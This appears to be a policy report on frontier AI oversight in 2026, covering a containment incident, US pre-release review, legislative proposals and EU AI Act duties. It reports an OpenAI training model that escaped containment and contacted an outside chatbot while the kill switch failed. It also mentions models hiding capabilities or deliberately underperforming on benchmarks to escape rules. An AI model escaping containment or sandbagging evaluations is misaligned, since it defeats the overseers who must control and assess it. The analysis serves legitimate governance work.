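Monitoring is useful only if someone can act on it in time. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the work. The kill switch had failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

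According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company now has a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds don't include the time taken to reach that decision, so a fast shutdown helps very little if staff spend two hours deciding whether an alert is serious. The system covers OpenAI's research computers, not its customers' use of released models.

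In August, OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its newest model for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. These pauses, like the one on staff access in July, delayed the company's work but didn't cut off any customers. Rolling back a model after general release is harder because businesses may already depend on it.

The developer in the example should therefore set its rollback conditions before the release. It could decide to limit cybersecurity requests to verified users again after two confirmed break-ins using the model within a month. Ordinary customers could still use the model to write emails. Without such a rule, staff would have to argue about how serious the problem was while sales were growing.

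### How much evidence is enough

Aviation regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Frontier AI has no accepted numerical standard like this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal obligations, defines a systemic risk as a foreseeable event that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The definition specifies how severe the harm must be but gives no maximum acceptable probability.

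Suppose the developer accepts at most a 1% chance per year that an attacker uses its model to cause more than $1 billion in damage. It expects 1,000 people a year to try to misuse the model, and 8.5% of them to get past its refusals. If monitoring stops 95% of those 85 people in time, about four attacks go ahead. If each has a 1% chance of causing damage on that scale, the yearly risk is about 4%, and the developer shouldn't release the model. If monitoring stops 99% of them, the risk is about 0.9%, and the developer can release it.

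The decision depends on whether monitoring catches 95% or 99% of attackers. The developer can't learn this from ordinary use because it doesn't know about the attackers it has missed. It could hire people to pose as attackers. If it hired 300 and monitoring caught them all, the 3/n rule would put the miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. But the most skilled criminals may not behave like the people it hired. The number of attackers and the damage each could do are even harder to estimate.

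Developers could borrow risk management methods from more experienced industries, as *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes. The paper recommends doing much of this work before the final training run, when a company has spent less on the model and can change its plans more cheaply. But developers would still lack anything like the airlines' decades of accident records, and a frontier model may be on sale for only a few months before its successor replaces it.

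Even a perfect estimate wouldn't settle whether 1% is acceptable. The developer might accept it because the model helps thousands of companies repair their networks. A hospital that doesn't use the model gets less of that benefit and may want a limit of 0.1%. Under current company frameworks, the developer sets the limit for both. It should at least publish its limit and estimate before the release, so that people who bear the risk can challenge them.

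## Government review before release in the United States in 2026

A government can set or challenge a developer's safety limit on behalf of people who never agreed to the risk. The Trump administration at first showed little interest in this role. On its first day in office, it revoked a Biden-era requirement that AI companies submit safety tests to the government, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). But officials grew worried when Anthropic's and OpenAI's models proved very good at hacking. In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In June, the president set up a voluntary review of new models, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force two models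 off the market.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a review of AI models before release. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) contains the full text.

Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The answer depends on classified tests of how well the model can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model has reached the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. If it has, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives the model. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

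The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. This could help small organisations that companies' own partner programmes leave out.

Developers don't have to take part, and Section 3(c) rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for AI models. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, find no penalty for staying out, but expect that companies that do may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that the voluntary process could "harden into de facto compliance expectations".

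Under the order, the developer can give the model to its partners after 30 days, whatever the government has found. The Food and Drug Administration also has 30 days to review a new drug before the first human trial, but it can stop the trial. The order sets no minimum length for the partner stage and no condition for ending it, so the developer decides when to move to general release. The order also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was bad at hacking wouldn't be a covered model.

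A May draft of the executive order gave the government up to 90 days for review before release, but some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump cancelled the signing planned for 21 May. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that the order shouldn't "get in the way of that lead" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, then secured the shorter period and kept the framework voluntary, although others wanted it mandatory, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

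Thirty days is enough to run existing tests, since an AI model can attack a simulated company network in less than a day. It is too short to build a new test for an unexpected ability. The UK's AI Security Institute needed five months to build its hardest simulated network. But a 90-day review would have used up almost half of Anthropic's lead over Google, which had a comparable model less than seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

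### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using either model. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably screen users by nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available.

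The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. The most likely basis is a 2018 export control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). This law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department often sends such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

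Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which explains why the order was based on nationality. But nationality is a poor guide to the risk of misuse, because an American criminal can misuse a model just as easily as a foreign one.

The letter didn't explain the danger in any detail. Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a jailbreak that gave Fable 5's users access to the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak worked only in one narrow case and that it would get similar help from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, hardly any developer could release a new frontier model.

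Anthropic had a financial interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders can't judge who was right without seeing the government's evidence. But if the jailbreak did work on GPT-5.5, withdrawing only Anthropic's models gave the public little protection.

The secrecy also made it easy to suspect a political motive. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts, in which the company tried to keep its models from being used for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, couldn't tell whether the new order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme view of national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, partly blamed Anthropic for convincing the government, through its own advertising, that its models were dangerous.

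The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the original order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed export licences, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

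Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the government, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026). But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear which technical changes, if any, had satisfied the Commerce Department. Lutnick's public explanation was that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Other developers therefore couldn't learn from the case how strong their own safeguards had to be.

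The order was a very fast rollback, since Anthropic switched off the models within hours, but it was much too broad. It cut off defenders who were using Mythos 5 to repair software and people who were using Fable 5 for ordinary work. The department could have asked Anthropic to block all cybersecurity help from Fable 5 until it had fixed the jailbreak, much as California later barred Waymo's cars only from freeways.

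### The preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before releasing the preview on 26 June. According to Axios, the company knew it might have to release the model gradually, but it didn't expect the government to approve customers one by one. OpenAI sent the names of possible customers to officials, who gave feedback, and about 20 companies got access at first.

OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. But when OpenAI agreed to the preview, the government's order still kept Anthropic from offering Fable 5 to anyone, so any developer in OpenAI's position would have had good reason to worry about refusing.

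OpenAI had already tested Sol, the model's most powerful version. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but never produced a working one, according to Roytburg and Nolan. OpenAI therefore rated it below the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company also used 700,000 hours of computing time to run automated attacks against the model and planned two more weeks of attacks by human testers before general release.

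During the preview, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared the model for wide release. OpenAI announced late that night that the model would go on sale on 9 July, which it did.

Axios named the testing centre but didn't report any test results or resulting changes to the model. If the centre found a problem and OpenAI fixed it, the delay was probably worthwhile. If the centre only repeated OpenAI's tests, the public got a second assessment but couldn't read it. Even a one-page summary of what the government tested would have helped people tell which of these happened.

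It also matters who made the decision. A hospital attacked with the model, for example, would want to know who was responsible for releasing it. The White House denied approving the release and insisted that decisions about timing "rest entirely with the companies". If that is right, OpenAI alone is responsible, but if the government did approve the release, officials share the responsibility and should have to explain their decision.

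OpenAI accepted the preview as a short-term step but didn't want this kind of review to become the "long-term default". It objected that the process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners in other countries. OpenAI also loses sales during a delay, but it is right that 20 companies are a tiny share of the world's defenders. It wanted the government to replace case-by-case negotiation with a process that developers could follow for every new model.

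### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed such a process on time, but it didn't publish the details. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a group of invited companies.

People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define either. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several agencies, rather than a single office, would take part.

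Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version. This makes the test results more relevant to what customers will use. But by then the developer's own staff may have been using the model for months, so the review does little to reduce the risks of internal deployment. Developers are also less willing to make large changes to a finished model.

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret: a developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a detailed account of a successful attack could help criminals. These reasons don't apply to deadlines or the rules for choosing partners. The framework isn't classified, but a White House official told Axios that this didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. When Semafor asked why the framework was private, the White House didn't respond.

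The government has been more open about why the framework is voluntary. The order says "overly burdensome regulation" stifles innovation, and Trump wants to stay ahead of China. The concern about China is serious, because a long mandatory review could delay American developers while Chinese ones continued. But publishing the framework wouldn't slow developers down, and it would help them prepare for the review and finish it sooner.

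Keeping the rules secret gives an advantage to the large companies that have seen them. People in the industry told Semafor that developers outside the meetings may not volunteer for a review they know little about. The secrecy also creates uncertainty for allies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could become trusted partners.

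People who usually disagree about regulation criticised the secrecy. Nolan (2026) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger federal rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only tech companies can read it. Adam Thierer, who wants fewer rules, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". By September, a coalition from the left and right was calling for the framework to be published, Stan reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). The White House hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

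### The exemption for open weights

The framework doesn't apply to models with open weights. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) notes that these are less capable than the best American closed models. Reviewing the closed models first is therefore reasonable. Many open models also come from Chinese developers, who would be unlikely to volunteer for a test designed by an American intelligence agency.

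But review before release matters most for open weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. The exemption also gives developers an incentive to publish weights to avoid review. If two American companies built equally dangerous models, and one sold access while the other published the weights, the government would ask to review only the first model, even though the company could withdraw it at any time. Administration officials told companies in August that they were considering adding open models to the framework, according to the Daily Signal.

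Outsiders can't easily tell how the government has used the framework since August, because the order doesn't require it to announce which models it has reviewed. For example, Google may have restricted Gemini 4 Carbon at first without any request from the government. Anthropic's Specialized tier is a clearer example of cooperation. The company and the government review applicants to the tier together, much as the order proposes for trusted partners.

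### The Super Intelligence Force

Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

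Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). It plans to consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

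The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control over AI models. The report's scope is broader than that of the executive order, which covers only hacking. The task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

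The task force is also building a system for developers to report break-ins, jailbreaks and other problems early. This could give the government information about a model after its release, which a 30-day review can't provide. With a shared procedure for reporting jailbreaks, Anthropic might have been able to fix Fable 5 in June without withdrawing it.

Such a system works only if companies trust the people who receive the reports. Emil Michael, the defence official in charge of building it, has publicly attacked Anthropic and its executives, according to Kahn. A company that expects officials to use a report against it may describe the problem as vaguely as it can. Clear rules on how the government may use a report would make honest reporting safer for companies.

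### Criteria, appeals and repairs

The preview of GPT-5.6 resembled a staged release because it had a limited first group and a decision about when to widen access. But nobody had published what evidence OpenAI needed to show. California publishes what driverless car companies must show before each stage. Neither OpenAI nor anyone who wanted to check the government's decision had a comparable list.

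The process also did not include an appeal. If OpenAI proposes a hospital group as a trusted partner and an official objects, the hospitals may never learn they were considered, and the order gives them no right to an explanation. They could try to sue under another law, but a court would probably take longer to rule than the preview lasts. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics fear officials could use such a system to discriminate between companies. Even if officials never do, a company that loses access has no good way to tell whether safety was the reason.

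Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent and fair process set out in law. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to run the review and the public to be able to question it, according to Nolan.

Some fixes wouldn't need a new law. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu points out that the NSA director helps set the standard for covered models and also decides which models meet it. If the tests are badly designed, no outside expert is in a position to notice. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models as a third party. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

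These centres already have secure facilities, work with the agencies involved, and don't depend on money from AI developers. But they depend on the government, so they would be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting political pressure. A 30-day review also leaves little time for another assessor, so the centres would have to work at the same time as the agencies.

Liu also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A water company could then qualify because it runs essential systems and can keep the model secure, whether or not it has contacts at the White House. Publishing the criteria would cost little and wouldn't reveal anything about the classified tests.

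Published criteria would also make an appeal possible, because a rejected applicant could argue that it meets them. The government could give written reasons and let officials who weren't involved in the first decision reconsider it within a few days. If the government wants to hold back a model, its reasons could describe the type of problem without explaining how to exploit it. For example, it could write that "the safeguards fail against repeated requests for attack code", so the developer would know what to fix while a criminal would get very little help.

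## Proposals to make review before release a legal duty

The American review of new models is voluntary and rests on an executive order, so officials could adopt published criteria and a quick appeals process, then drop them at any time. A law would bind the government as well as the developers. Between June and December 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives, and Microsoft each proposed binding rules for frontier models.

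### What became of the 2023 proposal

Anderljung and colleagues set out the main options in 2023. They wanted safety standards for frontier models, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were building, and enforcement of the standards. A regulator might fine developers that broke the standards, or require a licence to release a model or even to train one.

California and New York now require developers to disclose how they manage serious risks. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a similar bill that adds independent audits, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. None of the three measures requires a developer to get a licence before release. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills and foreign rules up to June 2026. The strictest state bills failed, while milder ones that matched what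 developers already did became law.

### Three designs from AI companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks transparency is no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he proposed rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which has to certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. Outside testers would check the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release.

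The detailed version, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), is milder than the comparison with aviation suggests, because a developer wouldn't have to wait for a certificate before releasing a model. It would publish its test results when it released a model, and a report on the risks of all its models at least every six months. An independent evaluator would review that report, but a model could already be in use before the review was finished. If the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, or the developer had skipped the evaluation, an agency could seek fines or stop the developer from releasing further models. In extreme cases it could restrict models already on sale.

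Anthropic also lists ways to keep the agency from abusing its power, such as requiring it to persuade a court before imposing any penalty and letting it act only on listed violations, not on its own opinion of a model. The order against Fable 5 that same month shows why a developer would want such limits.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The industry would provide most of the money, so that the body could afford good researchers and enough computing power. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model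 would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the dangers grow.

The standards body would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier models, regardless of their country of origin or whether their weights are open. This would cover a small developer that used a cleverer method to reach a dangerous ability with little computing power. But a developer would learn only after training that the rules applied to its model, and a model that deliberately did badly on the benchmarks would escape the rules. The essay also leaves open who decides that the tests are good enough to become compulsory. If the developers who pay for the body have a say, the voluntary period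 could last for years.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait*, published on 8 December 2026, would make government tests compulsory before the release of "frontier-defining" models, in addition to tests by the developer and by independent assessors. After a bad result, officials could first ask for more information or more tests, then require safeguards, monitoring or conditions on deployment, and finally limit the developer's access to computing power. In June the Commerce Department had no such steps and went straight to barring every foreigner from two models.

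Microsoft's proposed safety law would let officials halt frontier releases, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges*, reports that it would exempt open-weight and smaller models. If so, it would leave the same gap as the current American process.

### The FRONTIER Act

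Only one of the four proposals, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is a bill. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July. Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places more duties on larger developers. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a new model by the day of its release and tell the government about serious incidents within 72 hours. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to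 hire an independent verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safety measures were adequate, including for models that only the developer's own staff use.

"Adequate" here means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier therefore has to count what people lose if a good model stays off the market, which answers Sunstein's complaint about one-sided precaution. But a model's customers get most of its benefits, and the test would allow a very useful model to impose a large risk on people who never use it.

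Models would not need approval before release, but the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict one that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning roughly that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion in property. The first order would last up to 45 days. The Secretary could then issue a 90-day order and renew it, but only with a new finding each time. A company that broke an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

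The bill gives a developer much more protection than Anthropic had in June. The Secretary would have to describe the danger, state the conditions for lifting the order and explain what to repair, if a repair was possible. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days and get a decision within another 30, with the burden of proof on the Secretary. But no court could review the first order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this timetable they could have ended before the hearing was over.

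Officials, including the president, couldn't use any other law to restrict a model on the grounds that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. They might still restrict it through export controls by giving a different reason, such as a lesser threat to national security.

Some of the bill's details would weaken it over time. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, although better methods may let developers build dangerous models with less computing. The verifiers would also start late, although the Secretary's emergency powers have no such delay. If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of that year, and the largest developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. The first assessment might not come until 2029.

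The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, including any requirement for outside approval before release. The June draft limited this to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the July bill sets no end date. Americans for Responsible Innovation would accept only a narrow federal override of state laws, and only if the government kept final authority over private assessors. Anthropic's position is similar. These limits seem right, because a state that thought the federal rules too weak would otherwise have no way to add its own requirement for approval before release.

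King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers the bill to its rivals because it licenses verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, where they would soon be out of date. Some in the industry objected to the audits and data-sharing in the June draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models. In early September the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

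| | Anthropic | Hassabis | Microsoft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, from developers with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending | Any model with high enough benchmark scores | "Frontier-defining" models | Over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger developers |
| Who tests | The developer, then an independent evaluator | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | The developer, independent assessors and the government | The developer; licensed verifiers assess the largest developers |
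| Who pays | Open: government money or a common industry fund are options | Mostly the industry | The government, for its own testing capacity | Developers hire their auditors and verifiers |
| Who can refuse | An agency, perhaps only through a court | The standards body, once passing is compulsory | The government | Nobody in advance; the Commerce Secretary in an emergency |
| Time allowed | No set period | Up to 30 days while voluntary, then no set period | No set period in the executive summary | No wait before release |
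| After release | Risk reports every six months, incident reports within 15 days | Developers and the body fix critical flaws together | Monitoring, incident reports and stepwise restrictions | Incident reports within 72 hours, verifiers' reports, emergency orders |
| Appeal | Fast court review | None described | None in the executive summary | A hearing, then a court |

### Thirty days or no release until approval

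The current American process lets a developer go ahead after 30 days, whereas the later stage of Hassabis's plan would make it wait until the model passed. The choice matters most when testers can't keep up, and at first they probably couldn't. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that most of what OpenAI's June proposal for regulation depends on doesn't exist yet, including test methods and assessment organisations. Anthropic also concedes that independent evaluation isn't a mature field.

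Suppose developers submit 100 models a year, counting large updates, and ten of them are dangerous. A full review takes less than 30 days, catches eight out of ten dangerous models and passes every safe one. If the agency has enough staff to review all 100, two dangerous models get through under either rule.

Suppose the agency has staff for only 50 reviews and takes the models in the order they arrive. Those 50 include about five dangerous models, and the agency misses one. The 50 models it does not review include about five more.

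| | Dangerous models released | Safe models still waiting after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Enough staff, either rule | 2 | 0 |
| Half the staff, release allowed after 30 days | 6 | 0 |
| Half the staff, no release until approval | 1 | 45 |

With too few staff, the time limit allows more dangerous models to be released, and the approval rule delays more safe ones. The approval rule's figure of one is low partly because five dangerous models are still waiting for review. A new model submitted at the end of the year would wait another year for review, and its developer would probably have built a better one by then.

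In this example, the unreviewed half contains nine safe models for every dangerous one, so the approval rule is better if releasing a dangerous model does more than nine times as much harm as holding back a safe one. The harm could easily be that much greater for a model that might help someone shut down hospitals, but it probably isn't for one whose worst fault is bad legal advice.

A law could therefore require approval for open weights and for models above a capability threshold, and apply the 30-day limit to everything else. The agency would also let fewer dangerous models through if it chose which models to review. If a quick screening test put nine of the ten dangerous models into the half that got a full review, about three dangerous models would be released under the time limit instead of six.

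Each rule also needs a safeguard against abuse. A developer facing a time limit could hand over its test results on day 29, so the time limit should start only when the application is complete. An agency with no deadline can avoid blame by never deciding, so it should have to give written reasons whenever a review takes longer than 30 days. A fee for each review would let the agency hire more testers when developers submitted more models.

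### Objections to compulsory review

Makers of open-weight models fear a law that only closed models can satisfy. Requiring developers to monitor users or be able to withdraw a model would in effect ban publishing weights. The makers argue that hospitals and start-ups would then have to rent AI from a few large companies, which could raise prices or cut them off, as Anthropic had to cut off Fable 5's customers in June. Open models also help defenders. A bank can use one to search its code for flaws without showing the code to another company, and volunteers can use one without applying for access.

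These are good reasons to leave most open models alone, and Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier. The reasons are weaker for the few open models at the frontier, because attackers would get them on the same day as the bank. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would come too late for these models, since the orders bind the developer and those acting with it, and a stranger who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them. A review before publication would still let the developer publish the weights later, once defenders had had time to prepare.

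Critics of licensing expect the largest companies to capture it. These companies can afford the lawyers, they employ most of the people who know how to test a frontier model, and officials may hope to work for them later. A $10 million assessment would take 0.1% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion and 10% of the budget of one that spends $100 million. Three of the four designs also come from companies that build AI models, which is suspicious. An industry-funded body that judges its members' rivals would be especially easy to capture.

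Size thresholds remove most of the burden on small developers, and the FRONTIER Act would require only the very largest ones to use a licensed verifier. Thresholds do less to prevent a company from picking a lenient verifier, which the bill allows. The Commerce Department could revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turned out to be unsafe, but that might be too late. Anthropic suggests a better arrangement, in which a common fund would pay the evaluators and the government would assign the best ones to developers at random.

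Critics of licensing also have to compare it with the current US system. Fortune (2026) reports that some people liken that system to licensing without legislation or clear rules. Such unwritten rules favour large companies even more than written rules do.

Supporters of a ban or a long pause think all four designs permit too much. By the time a model is ready for release, its developer may have used it for months. A thief could have stolen it, or it could have escaped from a test, as OpenAI's research model did in July. Testers also can't rule out that a model is hiding what it can do. These supporters argue that formal approval mainly reassures the public about a race that should stop.

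Parts of the proposals apply before release. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or internal use, and large developers would have to report on the risks of internal use about every three months. Microsoft wants limits on AI systems that do AI research with little human direction. A pause would also need inspectors who know what each developer is training and can check that the training has stopped. Registration and licensed verifiers would help provide these inspectors.

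But none of the four proposals stops a training run by default, and a review before sale can't prevent a disaster in the laboratory. None of them should satisfy someone who thinks the next training run itself carries an unacceptable risk. Amodei accepts that much stricter rules may become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than airliners, but he doesn't want to write those rules yet. He notes in the same essay that Congress can take several years to act, so a law that waits for clear evidence of that danger could easily arrive too late.

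## How safety requirements differ between jurisdictions

While Congress considers its options, developers that sell abroad must already follow other governments' rules. Suppose a Californian company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and wants to offer it to customers worldwide on 1 March 2027. The model is good at finding flaws in software. For each jurisdiction, the company needs to know whether the rules cover its model, what it must file, which tests it must run and who could stop the release.

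### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Act puts extra duties on models with "systemic risk", roughly those that could cause large-scale harm because they are among the most capable. It presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the company's model took 30 times that amount.

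The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If training takes 90 days at a steady rate, the model passes the threshold on the third day, and the company can calculate this before training starts. The Commission should therefore learn about the model long before customers do.

The Act leaves most of the detail on how to assess and reduce systemic risks to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Signing is voluntary, but regulators assume that companies following the Code comply with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta didn't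 sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Companies that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way and can expect more requests for information.

If the company in the example signs, it must finish a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, so by 15 February at the latest. The Commission's AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days. By 1 March the company must also send the office a report on the model that explains why its risks are acceptable. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter report at first and wait up to 15 business days for the full one, so customers could be using the model for three weeks before the office receives it.

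The Code requires state-of-the-art tests for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful people. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so the office can check the company's interpretation of the results. It must also justify any decision not to use outside testers. The company sets its own limit for acceptable risk, adds a safety margin and promises not to release a model that exceeds the limit.

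The Code lists "staging the access to the model" as one of eight examples of safety measures. A company could limit access to vetted users, expand it gradually "based on post-market monitoring", or withhold the weights at first. This is staged release in the full sense, but the Code doesn't require it. The company can open the model to everyone at launch if it can argue that its other safeguards make the risk acceptable.

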